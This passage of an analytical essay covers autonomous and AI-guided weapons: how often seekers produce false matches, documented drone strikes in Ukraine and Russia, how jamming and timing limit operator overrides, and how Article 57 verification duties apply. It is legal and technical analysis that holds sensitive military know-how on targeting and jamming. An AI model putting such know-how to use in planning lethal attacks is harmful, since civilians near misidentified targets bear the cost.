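| Independent, 2% each | 18% | 64% |
| 0.5% on most days, 15.5% on one day in ten | 13% | 30% |
| Every lookalike matches, or none does | 2% | 2% |

Correlated errors make a given search less likely to produce a false match. The average number of false matches is the same in every row (one per search with 50 lookalikes), so the errors must be concentrated in fewer searches. On the snowy day, the chance of a false match is 81% with 10 lookalikes and almost 100% with 50. One drone can hit only one lorry, but if a crew launches six drones with the same software that day, all six may attack lorries.

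When a seeker's errors cluster in particular conditions, the launch crew can avoid some of them. If testers have found that snow confuses the seeker, for example, the crew can postpone a launch when it is snowing. Crews can't anticipate random errors this way, so their check is most useful when someone has tested the seeker in many conditions and told them which ones cause errors.

The 2% also needs a unit, because a false-match rate can be measured per vehicle or per image. A seeker may examine the same lorry in hundreds of video frames as it flies past. If 2% were the chance of a false match in each frame, and the frames were independent, 50 frames of a single lorry would produce the 64% chance of at least one false match. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the real figure would be lower, but a manufacturer who quotes an error rate per image hasn't said how often the drone will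 attack the wrong vehicle.

### Radar-hunting munitions

Munitions that home in on radars are the oldest example of search by class, and they don't need machine learning. Their seekers detect signals like those of an air-defence radar, which is a narrower description than a visual one such as "long vehicle with a tube on top". Few civilian objects transmit similar signals, so lookalikes are less of a problem, but a matching signal doesn't show who is near the radar.

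There is stronger evidence that such weapons exist than that anyone has used them autonomously. Brookings gives the Harpy's range as more than 300 miles and quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who defines loitering munitions as weapons that find and attack targets without a chance for a human to intervene. His definition is too broad, because manufacturers advertise many current models as human-in-the-loop. Bode and Watts noted that it isn't clear whether any force has used the Harpy autonomously.

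Brookings reports that Azerbaijan used loitering munitions successfully against Armenia's older air defences in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It also describes the value of radar-seeking drones to countries that can't afford stealth aircraft. This is good evidence that the weapons worked, but it doesn't show whether operators watched the video and chose each target or let the munitions home in on signals by themselves.

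### Russia's Lancet

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition known for attacks on Ukrainian vehicles and artillery. It is often mentioned in discussions of autonomous weapons, though there is little evidence that it is autonomous. Bode and Watts found a reference to AI for the Lancet-3 but concluded that the loitering munitions then in service appeared to use AI only "to a very limited extent".

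A reference to AI in the Lancet could mean that it follows an object its operator has marked (lock on live video) or that it searches for vehicles by itself. Strike videos can't easily show which, because a box drawn around a tank looks the same whether the operator or the software put it there. This evidence is too weak to cite the Lancet as a weapon that chooses its own targets. The better-documented Russian cases from 2025 and 2026 involve other drones.

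### Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance

The evidence for Ukrainian terminal guidance has improved much in two years. In 2024, the blogger Serhii Sternenko posted videos of small drones hitting a Russian tank and a parked car, and said the drones had finished the attacks by themselves despite jamming. He was also asking for donations to buy more than 1,300 of them. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's FPV Drones* called the claims "a bit overblown". Neither target was moving, so an autopilot that held the drone's last course after losing the signal could have produced the same footage.

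A moving target is a better test, because an autopilot holding its course would usually miss. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a soldier who took part in trials of the TFL-1 said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. In September 2026, the defence ministry ran tests in which each drone had to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Hindustan Times describes the requirements but does not report how many drones passed.

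Combat use no longer seems in serious doubt. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a weapons scholar, describes a Ukrainian drone that struck what was probably a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link to its operator. The operator had selected the target, and the drone guided itself through the final stage.

The frequency of such strikes is less certain. DroneXL says that terminal guidance was standard practice across Ukraine's fleet of small piloted attack drones by October 2025. Salon says that reliable estimates don't exist and that reports suggest drones with autonomous functions are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Trench Art dates large-scale adoption to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The strongest figure comes from a defence source who told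 Janes on 2 September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That many Hornets would still be a small share of several million drones, so the accounts can be reconciled if "standard practice" means that most units have the technology, not that most drones carry it.

Most claims about the TFL-1's effectiveness come from its manufacturer, The Fourth Law. The company told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that the module made drone strikes two to four times as effective for 10% more money. By 2026 it was claiming two to five times, for an extra 10% to 20%, according to Hindustan Times. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten launches in one trial all hit their targets, but a module with a 75% hit rate would still hit ten in a row about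 6% of the time.

These figures also don't measure whether the operator identified the target correctly. A hit means only that the drone reached the object the operator had marked. If the operator marked an ambulance by mistake, a better module would make the drone more likely to hit it.

Sources disagree on whether Ukraine also uses search by class. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, and more than a dozen people interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* agreed that no such weapons existed. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that every system on the battlefield still had significant human involvement, particularly in choosing the target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times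 that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Fedorov was in a position to know, and he had little obvious reason to invent something that could embarrass his country. But "autonomous mode" is as vague as "AI-guided", and an operator may have started the attacks that killed the soldiers by marking them as targets.

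Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, known as Operation Spiderweb, is similarly hard to classify. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. If this account is accurate, software may have selected the individual aircraft. But planners had chosen the bases, and a mistake there was unlikely to kill a civilian because an airfield full of bombers contains few civilian objects that resemble the targets.

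### Russian drones without an operator link

Russia's V2U has been in combat since February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Ukrainian analysts who took apart wreckage found a small Nvidia computer suited to running AI software. Salon reports that versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* describes the V2U as identifying and selecting targets independently.

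A missing radio is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by the end of its flight. It doesn't prove that the drone was searching for a class of target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either, and Russia has launched thousands of Shahed drones that work that way. Investigators need the software to tell which of the two a drone was doing.

In an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Russian crews launched about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Tom's Hardware, a New York Times investigation found that the computers from the wreckage were unencrypted.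 Ukrainian specialists could therefore read the terrain images that the drones used to navigate and the list of object classes that developers had trained the software to attack. The drone that hit the building was probably targeting propane tanks.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, although Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its products.

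Descriptions of the attack differ, even with the code available. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station and software then selected an object there. Salon accordingly calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. Hindustan Times says that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The disagreement is about whether the petrol station was the target, in which case people chose it and the software only refined the aim, or the search area, which would then have been very small.

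The deaths occurred because the drone failed to get past an apartment building on its way to the target. Nothing suggests that the software mistook the building for a propane tank, and even a perfect classifier would not have prevented the deaths. A successful attack could have been worse, because the drone would have hit propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Before the drone took off, whoever chose the station and the trained object class had already made the decisions that mattered most for the people nearby.

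## Stopping or correcting an attack after launch

Probably nobody could have called off the drone that struck the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, since Ukrainian air defences detected no radio signals from it. Many other weapons can receive commands in flight, so their operators have a late and often very short chance to correct a mistake.

### What a late override needs

Suppose a drone is on its way to attack a timber lorry that has been misidentified as a launcher. Stopping the attack requires a working link to the drone, information that reveals the error, enough time to understand that information, someone with the authority to call off the attack, and a weapon that can carry out the command. If each condition were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be met only about 59% of the time.

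An operator with a video link can still miss what the video shows. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Sami Said, the US Air Force general who reviewed the August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, called the presence of children in the courtyard two minutes before the missile launch "100 percent not obvious" from the footage. In a later interview with the New York Times, he said the video showed two children and four adults with nine seconds to go, but he still thought a viewer could easily have missed the children. Those images came before launch, when the crew could simply have held fire, and an operator with a shaky picture from a diving drone has a harder task.

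The person who knows about the error may not be able to stop the attack. A soldier near the forest may see logs on the back of the vehicle but have no way to reach the drone's operator. An operator who sees the logs but has to phone a commander before aborting might lose 15 seconds. A force can avoid that delay by letting anyone who sees the video call off the attack, while still requiring a senior officer's approval to start one.

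Finally, the weapon must be able to end its flight safely after an abort. If a drone can abort only by crashing, an operator flying it over a town must choose between continuing the attack and crashing it where it could hurt people. A Teledyne FLIR official told the trade publication Shephard (*SOF Week 2025*, 2025) that the company's Rogue 1 loitering munition has a mechanical fuze that lets the operator disarm and recover it during or after flight. This is the manufacturer's claim, but an abort of this kind is the most useful because the force loses little if the operator was wrong to stop the attack.

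### How much time is left

Suppose a seeker recognises its target from 2 km away and sends a picture to an operator. A drone flying at 50 m/s would hit the target in 40 seconds, and a missile flying at 250 m/s would hit it in 8 seconds. If the picture takes one second to arrive, the operator takes five seconds to decide, and the command takes one second to travel back, the command reaches the weapon after seven seconds. The drone would then be 33 seconds from impact and the missile one second from impact.

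In general, the time left is *D*/*v* − 2*L* − *H*, where *D* is the distance at which the seeker recognises the target, *v* is the weapon's speed, *L* is the delay each way and *H* is the time a person takes to decide.

One second may not be enough time to steer the missile far enough away. If it can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, it will move 25 metres to the side before it reaches the ground, and the blast could still kill the driver.

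Five seconds is also an optimistic estimate of the decision time. Participants in the aircraft-recognition experiments had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and had learned from the survey which features to look for. If the missile's operator took 7 seconds, the command would arrive a second after impact.

Waiting for a better picture leaves less time to stop or correct the attack, because the picture improves only as the camera gets closer. An object looks twice as wide at half the distance. The table assumes that the vehicle is 20 pixels wide at 2 km and that the exchange still takes seven seconds.

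| Distance when the operator gets the picture | Width of the vehicle | Time left at 50 m/s | Time left at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 20 pixels | 33 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 km | 40 pixels | 13 seconds | Too late |
| 500 m | 80 pixels | 3 seconds | Too late |

If the operator can tell logs from a launch tube only at 40 pixels, the missile's video link is useless for stopping a mistaken attack, even though the missile has a camera and an abort command. A loitering munition can avoid this trade-off between image detail and time to decide by circling within sight of the vehicle until the operator has decided.

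Several weapons can also need the same operator at once. If pictures from a group of drones arrive together, an operator who takes five seconds over each can check seven in time. With missiles, the operator can check only one. The arms company Anduril, quoted by Just Security, describes its Altius drones as working in teams "under the command of a single human operator", but that operator might not be able to check all their targets if the drones attacked together.

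### What happens if the operator does nothing

A crew cannot stop or correct an attack after launch if the weapon has no communications link. If the weapon can receive a cancellation but cannot send anything back, the crew can stop the attack, but someone else has to discover the error. This kind of link suits long flights. If a drone takes 80 minutes to reach its search area and a patrol reports after 50 minutes that refugees have moved into the area, the crew can cancel the attack without seeing the scene.

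If the weapon also sends back images, its own operator may notice the error, but the attack still goes ahead if the operator misses it, looks away or loses the link. A weapon that needs consent does not attack unless the operator approves. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort once an Altius has found a possible target.

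Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seeker matches the right object in 90 of 100 attacks and the wrong one in 10. An operator with a working link recognises eight out of ten wrong matches and never stops a correct attack. The table gives the average results when the link works in 70% of attacks and when heavy jamming reduces that to 20%.

| Weapon | Link works in 70% of attacks | Link works in 20% of attacks |
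|---|---|---|
| No link | 90 right, 10 wrong | 90 right, 10 wrong |
| Sends images, attacks unless cancelled | 90 right, 4.4 wrong | 90 right, 8.4 wrong |
| Sends images, attacks only with consent | 63 right, 1.4 wrong | 18 right, 0.4 wrong |

With a fairly reliable link, requiring consent prevents three more wrong attacks than relying on cancellation, but it also blocks 27 correct ones. Under heavy jamming, it blocks 72 of the 90 correct attacks, and few commanders would accept that in a war they might lose. If they switch to cancellation, their operators will stop fewer than two of the ten wrong attacks.

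A force can often change whether a weapon needs an operator's consent to attack. Most manufacturers of loitering munitions advertise human control, but ICRC (2023) observed that some also hint that their weapons could attack without it. Outsiders can rarely tell which setting a crew used. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said the Turkish Kargu-2 may have been used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out its strikes from start to finish.

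Off-board systems may also be moving from requiring a person's consent towards relying on a person to cancel. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The document envisages a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be accurate, since the doctrine describes future systems. But while an officer who initiates each action can prevent an attack by doing nothing, an officer who monitors actions started by software would need, for every action, a communications link, information showing that the attack should be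 stopped, enough time, the authority to intervene and a weapon that can still be stopped.

### Why jamming works against the operator twice

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to put more autonomy into weapons, because a drone that depends on its operator is useless without a signal. Jamming also prevents the operator from overriding the weapon, so the attacks in which the software acts alone tend to be the ones that nobody can stop.

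The link between a drone and its operator is often weakest just before impact, when viewers of drone footage often see the picture break up or vanish. TWZ notes that forces in Ukraine increasingly mount jammers on the vehicles that drones attack, and that small drones fly very low in the final approach, where terrain blocks the signal. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a drone that closes from 1 km to 100 metres receives about 100 times as much power from a jammer on the target, while the signal from its operator stays about the same. The operator is therefore least likely to receive the last images, which would show the logs most clearly.

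An operator can also lose only the video or only the ability to send commands. Without video, the operator can still cancel the attack but can't tell whether cancelling is right, while an operator who has only video can see the drone diving at a lorry but can't stop it.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) respond to such limits by questioning whether continuous control is the right goal. They list restricted bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the conditions that distinguish military robots from civilian ones. They argue that, as machines become more autonomous, people should command them much as a commander directs subordinates, by setting the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk in advance. This fits how forces already use weapons that lose contact. However, a commander can leave a lieutenant alone partly because the lieutenant will notice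 when the order no longer makes sense, for example if a family is picnicking beside the supposed launcher. A seeker that recognises a few classes of vehicle is far less able to notice this. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of this style of command as only partly applicable to machines.

### Continue, abort or wait

Someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. This choice can be an ordinary menu setting. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page from the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad, lists the default action as returning and the default delay before the drone reacts as 60 seconds. A long delay makes sense for an aircraft that may pass briefly behind a hill, but an attacking drone could hit its target before the setting takes effect. In the earlier example, a drone that lost its link 2 km from the target would hit it after 40 seconds,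 before a 60-second delay ended.

**Continuing** after the link is lost is easiest to defend when a person has just picked the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only in the final dive. The identification was therefore recent, although a bus could still pull up beside the target in those last seconds. If the weapon was searching for a class of object when the link failed, continuing means relying on the seeker alone to identify the target.

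Aborting an attack protects the people near a doubtful target if the weapon has somewhere safe to come down. However, the enemy can trigger aborts by jamming constantly around anything valuable.

**Waiting** for the link to return lets the drone still either attack or abort for as long as its fuel lasts. Meanwhile, the drone may be shot down, the launcher may leave, and the crew's information about civilians in the area gets older. If the drone waits ten minutes and then attacks on the original approval, it may hit civilians who arrived after the crew last checked.

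The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The directive doesn't prescribe a response for every lost link, so a drone that loses its link but stays inside those limits could apparently continue.

A weapon that has stopped an attack also needs a rule for starting again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that software should withdraw permission to attack as soon as the supporting evidence fails, but restore it slowly. Otherwise, a signal that fluctuates around a threshold could switch permission on and off every few seconds, and one clean video frame could restore permission after half a minute of corrupted ones. A thermostat avoids a similar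 problem by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. For a weapon, the stricter condition for restoring permission might be evidence that stays good for some time, agreement from a second sensor, or a new decision by an operator. Without such a rule, an enemy could influence when the weapon is allowed to attack by jamming in short bursts.

Oktenli anticipates the objection that this would let an enemy create a safe zone by jamming constantly. He answers that a weapon could lose permission to attack but still navigate, track the target or pass on data, and that it might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. The first answer makes a jammed weapon more useful but leaves the jammed area safe. The second reduces the safe zone, but only by letting the weapon attack without a person, so commanders still have to choose how many valid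 attacks to give up to prevent wrong ones.

### When the seeker has to find the target again

Combined systems add a difficulty even when every link works, because the seeker has to find the same launcher that people approved minutes earlier.

Suppose a satellite photographs the launcher, review and approval take four minutes, and a drone then takes six minutes to fly 18 km at 50 m/s. The recorded position is 10 minutes old when the drone arrives. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s can travel 6 km in that time, so the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres around that position. Doubling the delay would quadruple that area, although roads and rivers rule out much of it in practice.

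A missile flying at 250 m/s would cover the 18 km in 72 seconds, leaving a radius of about 3.1 km and roughly a quarter of the area to search. The faster weapon is therefore much more likely to find the right vehicle, but it leaves an operator only one second to correct a mistake.

If there is one lookalike, such as a crane, in every 10 square kilometres, the drone's circle contains about 11 and the missile's about three. If each weapon searches its whole circle, with the 2% false-match rate used earlier and independent errors, the drone has a 20% chance of at least one false match and the missile has a 6% chance.

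The seeker may also recognise a launcher correctly and still attack one that nobody approved. If the circle holds the approved launcher and two others of the same type, and the seeker is equally likely to find any of them first, it will attack one of the others two times in three. That launcher may also be a lawful target, but the staff estimated the danger to the farmhouse beside the forest, and this launcher could be parked outside a clinic. Investigators would find that the satellite image was labelled correctly, the approval was properly considered and the seeker worked as designed.

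In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. US policy doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be held responsible for an unlawful strike on one of them. At 10 m/s, the original tanks could have moved up to 12 km, and tanks from other units could have taken their place.

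The US directive addresses part of this problem through the concept of the seeker's "acquisition basket", roughly the space in which the seeker can acquire a target when it switches on. A missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are inside the basket. A launcher that can move at 10 m/s is certain to be inside a basket with a 1 km radius only if its last known position is less than 100 seconds old. A wider basket is more likely to contain the launcher, but it is also more likely to contain other objects that the seeker could mistake for it, such as a crane.

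Frequent position updates can shrink the circle. If a drone keeps the launcher in view and sends its position to the weapon every 10 seconds, the launcher can move only 100 metres between updates. This requires a link to the weapon, which jamming can cut, and the drone must still be following the right vehicle. If it mistakenly began following the timber lorry at the bridge, the updates will guide the weapon to the lorry.

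Oktenli's article suggests tying permission to attack to the evidence that justified it, so that a change in the target's track, the sensor picture or the model version cancels the permission. In the bridge example, losing sight of the launcher would cancel the permission until someone identified the vehicle again. Commanders would miss some chances to attack launchers, because vehicles in a war often pass under bridges and trees.

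### The case for a seeker's late look

A seeker scans the target area after everyone else has finished looking at it. If a strike was approved using a ten-minute-old image of a launcher that has since driven away, a bomb aimed at the old coordinates will hit whatever is there now, perhaps a family collecting firewood. A seeker that finds no launcher can abort the attack, but the approver could not have known from the image that the launcher had left.

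The seeker can also act as a second check on the network's label, if it examines the same object. In the earlier example, a reviewer with separate evidence brought the share of correct alerts to 81%. Suppose a seeker then examines each accepted object, matches 90% of the launchers and 2% of everything else, and makes errors unrelated to the earlier ones. More than 99% of the objects it matches will be launchers. A convincing decoy could fool both checks, so the real figure would be lower, but this is still a strong argument for letting a seeker veto an attack.

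That benefit depends on what the seeker does when it finds no match. If it aborts, it can only reduce the number of objects the force attacks. But if it searches farther out, it can attack an object that people have never seen instead of the target they approved.

A seeker also usually has only one or two sensors, is trained to identify only a few classes of object, and has no access to the intelligence file, so it could not have corrected the outdated record at Minab.

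| | Off-board system | Onboard seeker | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness of information | Seconds old for live video, possibly years old for records | A fraction of a second old at impact | Minutes old at approval, fresh again at the seeker |
| Breadth of information | Several sensors, intelligence files, no-strike lists | What the seeker's own sensors can see, in the classes it has learned | Broad at approval, narrow at impact |
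| Last point of verification by a person | Approval, or a last look at live video | Launch, or shortly before impact if the weapon sends back images | Usually approval of the first identification |
| Last point of override | Weapon release, or later if the weapon accepts a cancellation | Launch without a link; with one, about seven seconds before impact in the example | The same as for the seeker, but only a person who sees its images can tell that the object has changed |
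| Typical failure | Several people approve one wrong or outdated label | The seeker matches a lookalike and nobody sees it in time | People approve the right object and the weapon attacks another |

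## What the law of armed conflict and US policy require

If several reviewers approve the same wrong label, or a seeker attacks a launcher that nobody approved, the legality of the attack under the law of armed conflict depends mostly on what people did to check the target. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions that applies mainly to wars between states. The United States never ratified the treaty. In addition to the law of armed conflict, US forces follow a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House has told the Pentagon to update.

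### The duties to verify and to cancel

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the treaty doesn't forbid attacking it. A military objective is, roughly, something that contributes to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, but a timber lorry qualifies only in some circumstances, such as when the enemy is using it to carry ammunition.

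The article also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, as hospitals do. The same applies if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include military considerations such as the risk to soldiers sent closer for a better look. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the treaty's negotiators considered making attackers "ensure" that their targets were military, but rejected this because an absolute duty seemed unrealistic. An attack on the wrong vehicle is therefore not automatically a breach, but a force that skips feasible checks can breach the duty even if it hits a real launcher.

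The verification that is feasible differs greatly between a fixed building and a moving launcher. The strike on the Minab school came at the start of a campaign whose timing the United States chose, so a lawyer assessing the strike would ask why nobody compared the old record with a recent image.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, collects standards from national manuals and the ICRC's commentary on the treaty.

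| Origin | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonably certain that the target is military |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| Britain | Free of substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, beyond mere speculation |

In the earlier example, 42% of the alerts were right when the reviewer saw only the model's image, and 81% were right when the reviewer had separate evidence. With no other information, an attack based on the first kind of alert would fail Norway's test, and one based on the second would pass. Whether 81% amounts to reasonable certainty is unclear, because these standards don't specify percentages.

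Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm an error would do. This is sensible advice for a commander, but a seeker's threshold has to be set as a number before launch.

The duty to verify continues until the attack begins. Britain's manual instructs forces to keep reviewing their target lists as new information arrives, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals state that being on an approved list isn't enough to verify a target. Denmark also calls for several types of intelligence on a target, preferably independent of one another. A track that fusion software built from three copies of one drone report wouldn't meet that standard.

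Under Britain's manual, the duty extends to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, including a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. A pilot who can refuse to release a missile may therefore share the duty, even if the cockpit display shows only a symbol and coordinates. The pilot must do only what is feasible, so most of the verification falls to the people who can see the evidence.

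The duty to cancel an attack applies only if an error becomes apparent to someone. An operator who sees that the supposed launcher is carrying logs must abort if there is still time. If the weapon sends back no images and nobody else is watching, the error may never become apparent, and the duty does little to protect the driver.

Article 57 requires feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so a commander with two suitable drones, only one of which can receive a late cancellation, would have a legal reason to use that one near civilians. The article doesn't expressly require a weapon to have a communications link.

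### Which states must follow these rules

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, Britain and most other NATO members. The United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it. Israel, Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan have not joined either.

States outside the treaty must still follow customary international law, the practices that states generally follow because they accept them as legally binding. Sari notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks. The US government has disputed some of the study's methods, but its own Law of War Manual calls for forces to take feasible precautions. According to Sari, the first precaution it lists is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information about a target.

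The treaty governed the Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia because both Russia and Ukraine have joined it. Customary law governed the US strike on Minab instead. The difference matters little for verification because the two rules are nearly the same, though a state outside the treaty has more room to argue about the details.

### Selection as a gradual narrowing

Article 57 doesn't mention machines. Sari argues that armed forces don't select a target in a single act that either a person or a machine performs. Many definitions of an autonomous weapon suggest otherwise, because they depend on whether the weapon can select a target without a person.

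In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, the alliance's political council first approves the kinds of target that forces may consider, such as missile units. Intelligence staff find possible examples and compile a file on each. Other staff test the sources, and the target's lawfulness is then considered at a validation stage. Commanders rank the validated targets and approve some of them. Finally, the crew must positively identify the object before attacking it. Each stage removes candidates, so selection is spread over many decisions and perhaps several weeks.

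An autonomous weapon takes over only some of these decisions. Sari considers it unrealistic for now to expect a weapon to make all of them, because it would need computing power and access to intelligence close to those of a headquarters. At the other extreme, a missile sent to destroy one launcher that people have already picked doesn't select anything. The weapons of interest are in between, where people choose a class of target and the weapon finds members of it.

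People have already decided what counts as a target, where the weapon may search and how close a match it needs. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

This usefully corrects the idea that a machine "decides everything" once a crew launches it, but people can exclude most objects and still leave the hardest distinction to the machine. Suppose a region contains 10,000 objects, and planners draw a search area that holds one launcher and 50 timber lorries that look like it. They have excluded more than 99% of the objects, but the seeker still has to tell the launcher from the lorries. At the 2% false-match rate used earlier, it has a 64% chance of matching at least one lorry if it examines them all.

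### Has anyone verified the object attacked?

An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept Sari's argument about narrowing and still object that nobody has verified the particular vehicle the weapon hits. A commander may know that launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the seeker is a launcher.

Sari agrees, and uses almost the same example, a rocket launcher and a lorry, to show that the duty concerns the specific object and not its class. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military target, and confirming that it is the object the force will attack. The last part can't happen at launch if the weapon hasn't found anything yet. The duty therefore continues after launch, and the gradual narrowing doesn't answer the objection.

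He answers that the machine may do the remaining part. Article 57 places the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but he reads it as leaving open which tools they use to fulfill that duty. But if a person could feasibly check the target more reliably than the machine, he argues, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. Where human involvement would sacrifice too much military advantage for the protection it adds, he would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four parts.

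The ICRC takes a different view, which Sari describes and rejects. It accepts that machines may do technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after launch, they must make that judgment beforehand for every strike the weapon could make in its search area while it is active. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration of operation.

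Sari thinks that reserving legal judgements to people leads to a dilemma. People can't verify an object that the weapon hasn't found yet, so anyone who holds this position must either call every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't do, or let the machine make some of those judgements.

The ICRC's position can work without banning every autonomous weapon, but it would limit them to places where people can account for nearly everything the seeker might match. In the earlier case of open sea containing only an enemy squadron, for example, the officer has in effect checked whichever ship the weapon finds, without needing to know which one it will be.

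The treaty requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person or a normally civilian object is civilian. Some lawyers argue that only people can doubt. Sari replies that a weapon can give effect to the presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only if the seeker's confidence score is calibrated for the place where the weapon is searching, because otherwise the same score could correspond to different levels of real doubt in different places.

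He contrasts two Israeli weapons to show how much the machine's share of target identification can grow. The Harpy looks for signals from hostile radars, and the signal itself puts an object in the target class. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, compares camera images with features it has learned for each type of target. Those features, such as a long shape with a tube on top, tend to accompany a launcher but don't make it military, so whether a match is correct depends on how well they track the property that matters under the law.

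Even when the match is perfect, the law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Sari points out that nobody can do this without knowing which target the weapon will attack and what is around it. He gives forces three options. The weapon can send information back to a person, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm and advantage itself, though almost nobody thinks current AI can do this well. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

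The last option is the most cautious, but it works only if the seeker can recognise such a risk. A seeker trained only on military vehicles wouldn't detect that a launcher is parked outside a clinic. Better recognition of launchers would reduce misidentification but not this risk, so civilian harm is the stronger objection to search by class.

### An approval and a search compared

The table applies Sari's four parts to an approval through an off-board system and to a search by an onboard seeker.

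| Part of verification | Off-board approval of one launcher | Seeker search for any launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors and analysts | Planners before launch, then the seeker |
| Judging its reliability | Analysts, if they look beyond the label | People set the threshold and the seeker applies it |
| Deciding that the target is military in law | Lawyers and the approver, for this vehicle | The commander, for launchers as a class |
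| Confirming that this is the object | Whoever takes the last look | The seeker |

With the approval, people can do all four parts, so both Sari and his opponents would accept that people can meet the duty, though they may not meet it in practice. Staff at headquarters validate what Sari calls an "intelligence construct", the target as its file describes it. If an analyst accepts the yellow box without looking at the image, and everyone afterwards relies on the analyst, nobody has verified the vehicle, even though a person chose it. The objection to autonomous weapons then applies equally to a system with several human approvals.

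The last part can also be missing, for instance if a rocket crew has only coordinates and nobody at headquarters is still watching the vehicle. The missile at Minab seems to have hit the building that planners chose, so the mistake there was in an earlier part.

For the seeker search, Sari would ask whether the machine is reliable enough for that place and whether a person could feasibly have done better. The ICRC would ask whether people knew enough about the area to judge every possible strike in advance. Both would probably allow a short search for warships in empty sea and reject a long search for lorries near a town. They would disagree about using a seeker that had tested as very accurate to search a forest with a few cranes in it.

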